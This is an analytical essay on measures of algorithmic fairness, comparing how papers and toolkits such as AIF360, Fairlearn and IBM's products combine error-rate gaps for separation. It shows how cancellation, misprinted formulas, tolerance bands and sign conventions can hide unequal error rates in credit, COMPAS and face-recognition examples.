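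Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object to the way in which these lotteries distribute chances. They applied Hardt and colleagues' method to the 2003 credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and found three problems:

- People with very different scores can have the same chance. A white applicant with a score of 25 and one with a score of 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, though the lower scorer was 6.6 times as likely to default.
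- People with almost the same score can have very different chances. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance at all, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.
- Some chances are open to only one group. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which the method never gave to white applicants, and no Black applicant had a 50% chance.

The second problem is familiar, because any threshold separates people with nearly identical scores. The first is harder to defend, because a lender with a more informative score discards that information inside the band.

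Small and colleagues replace the flat band with a curve, so that the chance of approval rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the score increases. On the credit data, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 then became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by no more than about 0.02 percentage points, and the error rates remained almost equal. Results with COMPAS scores were similar. The curves make the randomness more sensible but do not remove it, so two people from the same group with the same score can still get different decisions. People from different groups with the same score also still have different chances of approval.

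Allowing small gaps between the groups' FPRs and TPRs may remove the need for a lottery. Cruz and Hardt give a way to find the best thresholds when these gaps can be up to a chosen size. In one of their examples, allowing gaps of five percentage points was enough for each group to have an ordinary threshold. Requiring only equal opportunity also avoids a lottery if the score has enough distinct values, because the bank can move each group's threshold until the TPRs match.

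### The best attainable trade-off

Recent papers examine how much accuracy or profit any classifier must lose to reduce the gaps by a given amount, however developers build it. The best achievable combinations of accuracy (or profit) and gap size form a frontier, on which a classifier cannot improve one without worsening the other.

Wilms and Heitz describe this frontier for fairness measures based on a single rate, such as the TPR or the FPR. They prove that every classifier on it applies a fixed threshold for each group to a person's chance of the outcome, without randomising. The frontier depends only on the population, the costs and the fairness measure, so a regulator could estimate it and check whether a lender could have made the same profit with a smaller disparity. Their theorem does not cover separation, because separation constrains two rates at once.

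*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates such a frontier from soft labels, which give each person's probability of the outcome instead of a yes or no. It also builds the frontier from separate thresholds for each group, and moves along it by changing the weight on disparity relative to error.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) measures a classifier's usefulness by how much its prediction reveals about the true outcome, and its violation of separation by how much the prediction reveals about the group once the outcome is known. If classifiers may make random choices, the frontier (the greatest usefulness achievable at each level of violation) is concave, so removing the last of the violation reduces usefulness by at least as much per unit as removing the first. A developer can get as close as she likes to any point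 on the frontier by choosing at random between two deterministic classifiers.

This result supports aiming for small gaps instead of exact equality. However, Xu's measures are amounts of information, which a lender would still have to translate into wrong decisions or lost profit. Xu also proposes a training penalty that developers can calculate directly from data counts, without an adversary. On five datasets, including COMPAS and the census income data, the penalty produced stable trade-offs that were competitive with those of established methods.

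Xu identifies a case in which separation must reduce a classifier's usefulness, though it does not always do so. If the features other than the group reveal nothing about the group once the outcome is known, and every outcome occurs in every group, a classifier that satisfies separation can be no more useful than the best classifier that ignores the group. Hardt and colleagues' profiling scenario meets these conditions if we treat the language spoken at home as a stand-in for the group. By relying on the financial record alone, the bank in that scenario gives up the extra accuracy it would have gained from profiling its applicants.

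## How do averaged gap measures turn two gaps into one number?

To trade accuracy against separation, a developer needs to measure how far a classifier is from satisfying separation. Xu uses an amount of information, but most analysts subtract one group's rate from the other's. Kozodoi and colleagues do this for all three criteria. Their measure of independence, IND, is the absolute difference between the groups' approval rates. Their measure of sufficiency, SF, is the absolute difference between the groups' shares of approved applicants who repay. Separation is harder to score this way because it compares two rates, the FPR and the FNR, so subtraction leaves two gaps.

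F is the FPR gap and T is the TPR gap, each calculated as the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0. Since the FNR is 1 minus the TPR, the FNR gap is −T. Separation holds when F and T are both zero. The measures in use combine F and T in different ways, and the main difference is whether they take absolute values before or after adding.

### The measure SP

Kozodoi and colleagues' measure of separation is:

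SP = ½ |(FPR₁ − FPR₀) + (FNR₀ − FNR₁)|

The groups are in the opposite order in the second bracket. Replacing each FNR with 1 − TPR gives (1 − TPR₀) − (1 − TPR₁), which is TPR₁ − TPR₀, or T. Therefore:

SP = ½ |F + T|

The average odds difference is the signed mean of the two gaps, ½(F + T), so SP is its absolute value.

Kozodoi and colleagues describe SP as the "average absolute difference" between the groups' error rates. That phrase would normally mean ½(|F| + |T|), the average of the gaps' absolute values. Their formula adds the gaps before taking the absolute value, so a positive gap can cancel a negative one.

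In the invented bank that applies one threshold to everyone, the FPR is 1/4 in group 0 and 1/13 in group 1, and the TPR is 2/3 in group 0 and 1/3 in group 1. F is therefore −0.17 and T is −0.33. Both gaps are negative, so they don't cancel when averaged, and SP is 0.25.

The SP of 0.25 is the gap in approval rates that the groups would have if half the applicants in each group would repay and the error rates stayed as they are, although Kozodoi and colleagues do not give this interpretation. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. When p is ½, this becomes ½(TPR + FPR), and the difference between two such groups is ½(T + F), which is SP. With half of each group repaying, the bank would approve 46% of group 0 and 21% of group 1, a gap of 25 points. It actually approves 50% and 20%, so IND is 0.30.

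SP is therefore similar to IND, but with the difference in base rates removed. The two can still differ widely. The bank in the first table has equal error rates, so its SP is zero, but its IND is 0.21 because its entire gap in approvals comes from the difference in base rates.

The choice to weight F and T equally does not reflect how many people each gap affects or how much harm each error does. Default rates in Kozodoi and colleagues' seven credit datasets run from 4% to 33%. In a group where 4% of applicants default, a 10-point rise in the FPR changes the decision for 0.4% of the group, while a 10-point rise in the TPR changes it for 9.6%. SP gives both changes the same weight.

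### The misprint

The formula often appears with the last two subscripts the other way round. In the repository that holds their code, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann warn that the journal's PDF contains a typo, and that readers should swap the group subscripts in the last term. Without the correction, the formula is:

½ |(FPR₁ − FPR₀) + (FNR₁ − FNR₀)|

They refer readers to the preprint and the code for the correct version, but at least one version of the preprint also has the uncorrected order. The published results are a better guide to which formula they used. Across their experiments, SP and IND had a rank correlation of 0.95. The corrected formula should produce a correlation this high, because it is itself a gap in approval rates. The uncorrected formula should follow IND much less closely, because approving more people from one group raises that group's FPR and lowers its FNR, and the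 two changes offset each other.

Reversing the groups in both brackets would not change the result, because the absolute value removes the sign, but reversing them in only one bracket produces a different measure. The FNR gap is −T, so the misprinted formula equals ½ |F − T|, and the gaps cancel when F and T have the same sign.

The misprinted formula gives the gap between the two groups' balanced error rates. A group's balanced error rate is the mean of its FPR and FNR, which is the share of people the classifier would get wrong if half of the group truly belonged to the positive class. In the invented bank these rates are 29% and 37%, so the misprinted formula gives 0.08, while SP gives 0.25. For COMPAS, the corrected formula gives 21 percentage points and the misprinted one gives less than 1.

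The two formulas are sensitive to different faults. If a bank applies a stricter threshold to group 1, it approves fewer of that group's repayers and fewer of its defaulters. F and T are then both negative, so SP grows, while the misprinted formula's value may hardly change. If the bank instead has poor data on group 1, it tends to refuse more of the group's repayers and approve more of its defaulters. The gaps then have opposite signs, so the misprinted formula's value grows and SP may hardly change. An analyst could reasonably want either figure, but a reader who sees only "SP = 0.05" needs to know which formula produced it.

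Some researchers use the second quantity deliberately. *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* (2020) lists it, without the factor of one half or the absolute value, as the "error rate difference", which is the sum of the FPR and FNR in one group minus the same sum in the other. The paper lists the average odds difference separately. The name "error rate" is a little misleading here, because the sum of the two rates can be as high as 2, while the share of wrong predictions cannot exceed 1.

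#### Where the other form has spread

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, study credit scoring with several protected attributes and follow Kozodoi and colleagues in recommending separation for lending. They print the uncorrected formula but call it an average of absolute deviations, a description that matches neither form. Their 2026 paper, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, repeats the formula and the description under the name SEP.

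It is not known whether the code behind either paper follows the printed formula, which affects what the results mean. In the 2025 paper, one combination of two fairness methods has a separation score of 0.03 on a set of German loans. This means that the groups' balanced error rates differed by 3 points if the code follows the printed formula, or that their approval rates at equal base rates differed by 3 points if it uses the corrected one. Either way, the FPR and the TPR could each differ between groups by much more.

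Their papers also define "balanced accuracy" unusually, as the mean of the groups' accuracies. The balanced error rate instead averages over the two true outcomes within a single group, so it does not equal one minus this balanced accuracy.

The same reversal occurs in software documentation. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which explains the measures in the investment company Fidelity's open-source fairness library, defines "Average Odds" as ½[(FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (TPR₂ − TPR₁)], where 1 and 2 are the two groups. The accompanying text describes this as the average of the differences in FPR and TPR. But the second bracket reverses the order of the groups, so the formula gives the signed gap in balanced error rates. Running this library and another toolkit on the same small example would help show whether their figures are comparable.

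### The toolkits' versions

Most developers compute these measures by calling a function from a fairness toolkit, and functions with similar names combine the gaps differently.

#### AIF360

In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced IBM's open-source Python toolkit of the same name (AIF360). They included more than 71 measures of bias because they thought no single measure suits every context. They define the average odds difference as the mean of the FPR difference and the TPR difference.

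The current version of AIF360 has two functions that average the gaps. `average_odds_difference` subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and returns ½(F + T), keeping the sign. `average_odds_error` returns ½(|F| + |T|). The signed result depends on which group is privileged, which the function takes to be the group coded 1 unless the user changes the setting. With two groups, the absolute result is the same whichever group is privileged.

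AIF360's pages for `average_odds_difference` and `average_odds_error` both include the sentence "A value of 0 indicates equality of odds." This is correct for `average_odds_error`, which uses absolute gaps, because two absolute values can add up to zero only if both are zero. It is wrong for `average_odds_difference`, which uses signed gaps, because an FPR gap of +10 points and a TPR gap of −10 points also give zero.

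Yu and colleagues explain the signed measure more carefully. A value of zero means only that the sum of the TPR and FPR is the same in both groups. They therefore report the TPR gap as well, and separation holds when both figures are zero. A reader who has both figures, with their signs, can calculate the FPR gap by doubling the average odds difference and subtracting the TPR gap.

#### Holistic AI, MathWorks and IBM's monitoring product

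Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI systems, publishes a toolkit with the same signed measure. *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* gives the range as −1 to 1 and treats values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable, without explaining where that band comes from. In its worked example, the classifier is right about all four people in group a. In group b, it marks all three negatives as positive and misses one of the three positives. The FPR is 100 percentage points lower in group a and the TPR is 33 points higher, so the function returns −0.33. The mean of the absolute gaps would be 0.67.

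MathWorks, the company behind the MATLAB programming language, uses the absolute version in a credit-scoring example and calls it the average absolute odds difference (AAOD). The formula is the same as the one for AIF360's `average_odds_error`.

IBM's *Evaluation metrics* also lists both versions among the measures in watsonx.governance, a product for monitoring models in use. They compare a "monitored" group with a "reference" group. An older IBM page gives the signed formula as the FPR gap plus the TPR gap, where each gap is the monitored group's rate minus the reference group's.

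The newer documentation is less consistent. IBM's *Average odds difference metric* describes a difference in false positive and false negative rates, which, taken literally, is the gap in balanced error rates. It also gives the range as 0 to 1, but then explains what a value below 0 means. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* similarly mentions the TPR in one sentence and the FNR in another. This doesn't affect the result, because the TPR gap and the FNR gap have the same size and opposite signs, so their absolute values are equal. The choice between them matters only in measures that add the gaps before removing the sign, such as SP.

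#### Fairlearn and more than two groups

Fairlearn, another open-source Python toolkit, has a function `equalized_odds_difference` that by default (`agg='worst_case'`) returns the larger of the TPR difference and the FPR difference. With `agg='mean'`, it returns their mean. Each difference is the largest rate in any group minus the smallest, so it cannot be negative. For two groups, the mean option is therefore identical to AIF360's `average_odds_error`.

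The construction also extends to any number of groups, while AIF360's formulas compare one privileged group with one unprivileged group. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec face recognition software provide an example with three groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPR ranged from 0.04% for white people to 5.5% for Black people, a difference of 5.5 points. The FNR ranged from 0.6% for Asian people to 1.3% for white people, a difference of 0.7 points. The worst-case figure is 5.5 points and the mean is 3.1. The two differences come from different pairs of groups, so neither figure describes how any particular group compares with another.

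At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed 13.1% of Black people and 2.1% of Asian people. The worst-case figure rises to 11 points and the mean to 5.5. The higher threshold looks less fair by both figures, but its errors are missed suspects rather than innocent people brought to the attention of the police. All of these measures count a point of FPR and a point of FNR equally, and the user has to decide whether that is reasonable.

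Fairlearn also has an option, `method='to_overall'`, that compares each group with the overall rate instead of with the other groups. A large group pulls the overall rate towards its own, so its distance from that rate tends to be small. Two analysts may therefore report different "worst-case equalised odds difference" figures for the same predictions.

#### The formulas side by side

In the table, abs(x) means the absolute value of x. The last column gives each measure's value for the invented bank with one threshold, where F is −0.17 and T is −0.33.

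| Measure | Formula | Range | Can the gaps cancel? | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, corrected (Kozodoi and colleagues) | ½ abs(F + T) | 0 to 1 | Yes, if their signs differ | 0.25 |
| SP, uncorrected (Pérez-Peralta and colleagues) | ½ abs(F − T) | 0 to 1 | Yes, if their signs agree | 0.08 |
| Average odds difference (AIF360, Holistic AI, IBM) | ½ (F + T) | −1 to 1 | Yes, if their signs differ | −0.25 |
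| "Average Odds" (Fidelity) | ½ (F − T) | −1 to 1 | Yes, if their signs agree | 0.08 |
| Error rate difference (*Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*) | F − T | −2 to 2 | Yes, if their signs agree | 0.16 |
| Average absolute odds difference (AIF360, IBM, MathWorks, Fairlearn's mean for two groups) | ½ (abs F + abs T) | 0 to 1 | No | 0.25 |
| Worst-case gap (Fairlearn's default) | the larger of abs F and abs T | 0 to 1 | No | 0.33 |

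For any two groups, the average absolute odds difference equals the larger of the two versions of SP, and the worst-case gap equals their sum. For the bank, these are 0.25 and 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33. When F and T have the same sign, |F + T| is the sum of their sizes and |F − T| is the difference between them. When the signs are opposite, the reverse is true. Half the sum of the sizes is the average absolute odds difference, and adding half the difference between them gives the larger size, which is the worst-case gap.

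Both measures that do not allow cancelling are therefore at least as large as the published SP. If a lender reports an SP of 0.10, the larger of its two gaps is at least 10 points, but the reader cannot tell how much larger it is without the other version. If the lender published both versions, the reader could work out the worst-case gap exactly.

The worst-case gap is always between one and two times the average absolute odds difference, and it is twice as large when one of the gaps is zero. For example, a classifier with an FPR gap of 20 points and equal TPRs scores 0.20 by Fairlearn's default and 0.10 by AIF360's `average_odds_error`. Under a rule that accepts scores up to 0.1, this classifier would pass with AIF360 and fail with Fairlearn.

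### Sums and ratios

Some researchers add the absolute gaps instead of averaging them. The bound on an adversary's score in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* applies to such a sum. With two groups, |F| + |T| is twice the average absolute odds difference, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and ranks classifiers in the same order. A reader who mistakes the sum for an average will think the gaps are twice as large as they are.

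Measuring gaps as ratios instead of differences can change which gaps look large. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) compares two measures of how far apart two rates are. The first is the absolute difference, and the second is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, which is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when only one of them is zero. If a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high risk, the difference is 0.01, which looks negligible. The ratio measure is 0.5, because a Black defendant is twice as likely to be wrongly labelled.

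The ratio measure equals the difference divided by the larger of the two rates. Since a rate cannot exceed 1, the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference. A model whose ratio measure is at most 0.1 must therefore have a difference of at most 0.1. The reverse does not hold, since rates of 2% and 1% have a difference of 0.01 but a ratio measure of 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues also tested how much the choice between differences and ratios matters on real data. They drew 1.5 million sets of random parameters for a logistic regression model in each of several settings, using the COMPAS data and a collection of political statements labelled as true or false. Models with the same difference in FPR or FNR could have very different ratios, though the two measures tracked each other closely for overall accuracy. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer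 differences. The current practice seems to come from habit, since all five research teams they asked about using differences in recent papers had done so because earlier work did.

The recommendation is sound for rare errors that do serious harm, where doubling a small risk matters to the people who face it. But a ratio can also exaggerate a small gap. At a threshold of 0.85, the police software had an FPR of 0.6% for Black people and 0.0% for white people, which makes the ratio measure 1, its maximum. It would still be 1 if the 0.6% were 60%.

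Unlike differences, ratios also depend on whether the analyst uses the TPR or the FNR. COMPAS's FNRs were 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants, which gives a ratio measure of 0.41. The corresponding TPRs, 72.0% and 52.3%, give only 0.27, although both pairs describe the same decisions and differ by the same 19.7 points. Yeh and colleagues use the FNR in their experiments, but following their advice with the TPR would make any classifier that misses few people look much fairer. If a classifier misses 1% of one group and 2% of the other, the ratio measure is 0.5 with the FNR and 0.01 with the TPR.

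## Does a value near zero show that error rates are equal?

If a classifier satisfies separation, every measure in the table of formulas is zero. Only measures in which the gaps cannot cancel also guarantee separation when they are zero. An SP of zero shows only that F = −T, so the FPR gap equals the FNR gap. A classifier that makes both kinds of error more often in one group, by the same margin, therefore has an SP of zero.

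### Two ways to be unequal

Suppose a bank has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters in each group and tries two classifiers.

| Classifier | FPR, group 0 | FNR, group 0 | FPR, group 1 | FNR, group 1 | SP | Misprinted SP | Average absolute odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient to group 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Less accurate for group 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

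The lenient classifier approves 90 repayers and 40 defaulters in group 0, but 70 repayers and 20 defaulters in group 1. F and T are both −0.20, so they reinforce each other and SP is 0.20. The misprinted formula subtracts one gap from the other, which gives zero because the classifier makes 50 mistakes in each group.

The less accurate classifier approves 90 repayers and 10 defaulters in group 0, and 70 repayers and 30 defaulters in group 1. F is +0.20 and T is −0.20, so SP is zero. The bank approves 100 people from each group, but it makes 60 mistakes in group 1 and 20 in group 0.

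Kozodoi and colleagues note that separation penalises models that perform well only on the majority group. If group 1 is the minority, the second classifier is such a model, but their measure, SP, does not penalise it. They also write that a higher SP indicates a larger difference in model performance between the groups, yet SP takes its lowest possible value here even though the bank makes three times as many mistakes in group 1.

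SP can be zero even when the two groups' error rates differ as much as possible. If a classifier is right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about everyone in group 1, F is 1 and T is −1, so SP is zero. The average absolute odds difference is 1, its maximum.

The invented bank with sharper data on one group is a milder case. Its error rates were 12.5% and 25% for that group and 25% and 33% for group 0. SP is 0.02, but the average absolute odds difference is 0.10.

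On a plot of TPR against FPR, SP is zero when both groups lie on the same 45-degree line sloping down to the right, where TPR + FPR is constant. The misprinted formula is zero when both groups lie on the same 45-degree line sloping up to the right, where TPR − FPR is constant. These lines cross at one point, so the formulas are both zero only when the groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, which is separation.

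### Real classifiers

COMPAS resembles the lenient classifier. ProPublica's counts give an FPR 21.40 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and a TPR 19.73 points higher. SP is half the sum of these gaps, about 0.21. The misprinted formula takes half their difference, about 0.01. An analyst who used it would report that COMPAS almost satisfied separation, although both rates differed by about 20 points.

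F and T usually have the same sign, as here, when the gaps come from different base rates, and opposite signs when the gaps come from poorer prediction for one group. SP therefore counts in full the gaps that critics of separation, such as Long, regard as harmless. Because opposite signs cancel, it can miss the gaps that Hardt and colleagues most wanted the criterion to penalise.

Cancellation also occurs in a tutorial for AIF360, which uses a US survey of medical spending. The task is to predict who makes heavy use of health care, so that nurses can offer them extra support. One model includes a penalty for depending on race, a method called the prejudice remover. On the test data, its average odds difference is 0.052, and the tutorial describes the model as fair. But its TPR is 14.8 points higher for non-white people than for white people. Doubling the average and subtracting the TPR gap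 shows that its FPR is 4.3 points lower for non-white people.

The model is therefore better at recognising both heavy and light users of care among non-white people. The average absolute odds difference is 0.096, almost twice the published figure. On the data used to choose the threshold, the average odds difference was even smaller, at 0.025, although the TPR gap was 11.7 points. The test set had only 3,166 people, so chance may account for part of these gaps.

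The tutorial also calls this model slightly fairer than a logistic regression trained on reweighted data. This model's ratio between the groups' rates of positive prediction is closer to 1, but it is not fairer by separation, because the logistic regression's TPR gap is 0.4 points and its FPR gap is 2.7 points.

### What toolkit developers and guidance pages make of zero

Fairlearn's developers discussed cancellation on GitHub in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support "average odds"*. A contributor had proposed a function for the average odds difference, partly because AIF360 has one. It was meant for users who care equally about both error rates. One reviewer worried that a very low FPR could offset a very high FNR, and generally advised people to compute the two separately.

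Miro Dudik, another developer, then pointed out that the proposed function did not match AIF360's. The new one took absolute values before averaging, while AIF360's lets gaps of opposite sign cancel. A colleague was surprised by this and asked, "isn't that the whole point of considering the FPR and TPR separately". Rather than add a new function with a confusing name, the developers added an option to their existing one, with the worst-case gap as the default. The worst case also addresses the reviewer's worry, because even an average of absolute gaps lets a small gap dilute a large one.

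Elsewhere, people still read a signed average of zero as proof of fairness:

- *End-To-End Bias Mitigation* (2021), a paper on gender bias in deep learning, states that a model is perfectly fair if its average odds difference is zero. It makes the same claim about a TPR gap of zero. The bank's less accurate classifier is perfect by the first definition and 20 points off by the second.
- The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* equates zero with perfect fairness under equalised odds. Its list of limitations then warns that compensating differences can hide significant bias, which contradicts the definition above it.
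- Moldovan (2023), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, writes that an SP close to zero suggests perfect separation. The paper prints the misprinted formula and the corrected one in different places and calls both SP, so its zero has two meanings.

IBM's advice is inconsistent. Its page on the average odds difference in its monitoring product says that a score of 0 means both groups have equal odds. But IBM's *Advertising Playbook for AI Fairness 360* warns that the two differences being averaged "can cancel out and hide unfairness", and recommends taking absolute values before averaging. It describes the same problem with an averaged measure of sufficiency, where gaps of −0.08 and +0.12 average to 0.02.

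Bellamy and colleagues interpret zero as "equal benefit" for both groups. This is closer to what the signed measure captures, the gap in positive predictions at equal base rates. Two groups can benefit equally in that sense and still have very different error rates.

### Adding the gap in true positive rates

Reporting the TPR gap (which many toolkits call the equal opportunity difference) alongside the signed average fixes the test, as Yu and colleagues recognised. The bank's less accurate classifier has an average of 0 but a TPR gap of −0.20, so a reader of both figures would see the problem.

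The fix is only partial when both figures are close to zero but not exactly zero. If each reported figure may be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the FPR gap can be almost 0.3. Suppose the FPR is 10% in group 0 and 38% in group 1, while the TPR is 80% and 71%. The average odds difference is 0.095 and the TPR gap is −0.09, so the classifier passes both tests with an FPR gap of 28 points.

### Where the ±0.1 band comes from

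A test for equal error rates needs some tolerance. Yeh and colleagues observe that the error rates of fair models may be close but are almost never identical, and the estimates also vary by chance. The usual tolerance for the average odds difference is 0.1 on either side of zero. Moldovan uses the same range as Holistic AI, "for practical reasons", and also applies it to the TPR gap. Under Moldovan's rules, the prejudice remover model would pass on the average odds difference but fail on the TPR gap.

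The band probably spread from the web demonstration that IBM's researchers built for AIF360. Bellamy and colleagues report that they simplified the pages because early users found the first designs overwhelming. After more feedback, they coloured the range of values that counted as fair on each chart. Their account presents the colouring as a matter of clear design and does not state or derive the limits of the range.

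The closest precedent for a numerical limit is the four-fifths rule, which applies to selection rates. IBM's playbook extends the rule to protect both groups by treating ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. The AIF360 tutorial also sets a numerical limit for the ratio, but it says only that the average odds difference must be close to zero.

A ratio of 0.8 matches a difference of 0.1 only when the higher rate is 50%, as with rates of 50% and 40%. If the higher rate is 10%, the same ratio allows a difference of 0.02. The four-fifths rule concerns selection rates, so it would not justify a limit on error rates even if the two numbers always matched.

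How much inequality the band permits depends on the measure:

| Measure kept within 0.1 | Largest possible gap in either error rate |
|---|---|
| SP or the signed average odds difference | 100 points |
| Signed average and TPR gap together | 30 points (FPR), 10 points (TPR) |
| Average absolute odds difference | 20 points |
| Worst-case gap | 10 points |

Even the strictest version allows large relative differences when errors are rare. At a threshold of 0.80, the police software that the National Physical Laboratory tested had an FPR of 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people. SP is 0.03 and the worst-case gap is 0.05, both well inside the band, but a search for a Black person who was not in the database was more than 100 times as likely to return somebody else as the same search for a white person. Whether a gap of a given size is tolerable depends on what the error does to people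 and how often it happens, and a single limit for all uses doesn't account for either.

### A zero at one threshold

Even if every gap is zero at the threshold where the analyst measured it, the gaps may not be zero at other thresholds. Moldovan describes separation as holding at any cut-off, which no single value of SP can establish. The police software shows how much the threshold matters. Here F and T are the rates for Black people minus those for white people, in percentage points.

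| Threshold | F | T | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0 | −4.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.85 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.80 | +5.5 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | +39.4 | +0.1 | 19.8 |

An evaluator would find almost no difference at a threshold of 0.85 but a very large one at 0.70. F + T is negative at 0.90 and positive at 0.85, so SP must come very close to zero somewhere in between. A supplier free to choose the threshold for its report could advertise a value of almost exactly zero.

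One response is to compare the groups' whole score distributions. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues do this in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) for models that detect abusive online comments, where the choice of threshold can change the results drastically. Their "average equality gap" compares the scores of a random positive example that mentions a particular identity and a random positive example from the rest of the data. The gap is 0 if each is equally likely to score higher, and −0.5 or 0.5 if one always does. They calculate a second gap for negative examples.

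If the groups' TPRs are equal at every threshold, the gap for positives is zero. Here too, a gap of zero does not imply that the TPRs are equal at every threshold, because the measure averages over thresholds, and differences at high thresholds can offset opposite differences at low ones. It guarantees only that the TPRs are equal at some threshold between the two extremes.

Borkan and colleagues also simulated a model that separates abusive from harmless comments poorly for one subgroup. The gap was −0.48 for positives and +0.48 for negatives. Both are close to the worst possible values, but their average is exactly zero. Borkan and colleagues report the two gaps separately, along with three other measures, because they think a single figure is likely to hide essential information. In another simulation, the subgroup's scores had the same average as everyone else's but were more spread out,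 and none of the five measures detected a difference.

### Accuracy and subgroups

A value of zero is not evidence that the classifier predicts well, because approving everybody also gives zero. An institution can also shrink any gap in error rates as far as it likes by making its predictions worse.

Suppose that officials in Broward County had ignored COMPAS for a random 52% of defendants and labelled them by tossing a coin. The coin treats both groups alike, so both gaps would shrink by 52%, and SP would fall from 0.21 to just under 0.10. That is inside the ±0.1 band, but the share of Black and white defendants labelled correctly would fall from 65% to 57%. Without an accuracy figure, a reader cannot tell this change in SP from a real improvement.

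Equal rates between groups can also hide unequal rates within them. IBM's playbook cautions that a system may look fair by race and by sex separately and still be unfair to Black women. Suppose a bank has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters in each of four subgroups:

| | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 90% | 10% |
| Black women | 70% | 30% |
| White men | 70% | 30% |
| White women | 90% | 10% |

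The TPR is 80% and the FPR is 20% for Black people, white people, men and women alike, so even the measures that do not let gaps cancel are zero for race and for sex. But the bank makes three times as many mistakes about Black women as about Black men.

Yu and colleagues extend the average odds difference to such cases by adding the TPR and FPR for each combination of attributes, then taking half the difference between the largest and smallest sums. In this bank all four sums are 100%, so the extended measure is also zero, because the errors cancel within the subgroups as they did between two groups. Their companion measure, the largest TPR gap between any two subgroups, is 20 points.

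## Can the measure show which group is disadvantaged?

An institution that finds a gap in its error rates needs to know which group the gap hurts, but SP does not show this. The bank's classifier that was more lenient to group 0 had an FPR of 40% in group 0 and 20% in group 1, an FNR of 10% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and an SP of 0.20. If the groups swapped rates, F and T would both change from −0.20 to +0.20, but SP would stay at 0.20 because taking absolute values removes the sign.

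Kozodoi and colleagues write that a positive difference in error rates means "one of the groups" has a lower misclassification rate, without identifying the group. They say a positive difference in IND, their measure of independence, means group 0 is privileged. But IND is also an absolute value, so the published figure is positive whichever group the lender favours.

Some researchers start with a signed measure and then discard the sign. *Software Engineering for Fairness* (2019) explains that a negative average odds difference means the privileged group benefits more and a positive one means the unprivileged group does, but the paper then uses only absolute values.

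An absolute gap doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, so it can hide what a correction did. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained a small neural network to predict who earns more than $50,000 in US census data. The network's TPR was 8.7 percentage points higher for men than for women. They then retrained it with a limit on the difference between its average predictions for men and for women. The TPR gap was still 8.7 points, but now in women's favour, because the rate had fallen by 11 points for men and risen by 6 for women. Judged by the absolute gap alone, the limit would seem to have had no effect on the TPRs. These figures are averages over three runs that varied by about 5 points, so the close match between the two gaps is partly chance.

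### Reading the sign

A signed average gives −0.20 for the lenient bank and +0.20 for its mirror image. To interpret the sign, an analyst has to know which group's rates the software subtracts from the other's. AIF360 and IBM subtract the privileged or reference group's rates from the other group's, but the *Recall Difference (RD)* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) subtracts TPRs in the opposite order.

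In AWS's worked example, the favoured group has a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 33%, and the disfavoured group has a TPR of 74% and an FPR of 22%. The average odds difference is −0.15 in AIF360's order and +0.15 if the analyst subtracts in AWS's order. Both values describe the same decisions, in which the disfavoured group gets fewer positive predictions.

Knowing the order of subtraction is not enough to identify the disadvantaged group. Holistic AI subtracts group b's rates from group a's and tells users that a negative value indicates bias against group a. By this rule, the −0.33 in its worked example indicates bias against group a, although all four of the classifier's mistakes involved members of group b.

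The rule fails here because it counts every positive prediction as a benefit. It treats group b's three false positives as benefits to the group, and these outweigh the one positive that the classifier missed. If "positive" means "high risk", those three people are wrongly labelled, and the rule picks the wrong group as disadvantaged. If "positive" means receiving a loan, the rule is right only if people benefit from loans they cannot repay.

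COMPAS shows the same problem with real data. The positive prediction is a label that can keep someone in jail before trial, and Black defendants who did not reoffend got it almost twice as often as white defendants who did not. Yet ProPublica's counts give an average odds difference of +0.21 (Black defendants' rates minus white defendants'), which indicates bias against white defendants under Holistic AI's rule. Under IBM's rule, with Black defendants as the monitored group, a value above zero also means "biased outcomes" for the reference group.

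The analyst can correct the sign by making "low risk" the positive class. The TPR then becomes the share of non-reoffenders with a low score, and the FPR becomes the share of reoffenders with a low score. The new TPR gap is the old FPR gap with its sign reversed, and the new FPR gap is the old TPR gap with its sign reversed. The average therefore becomes −0.21, and Black defendants count as the disadvantaged group under the same rules.

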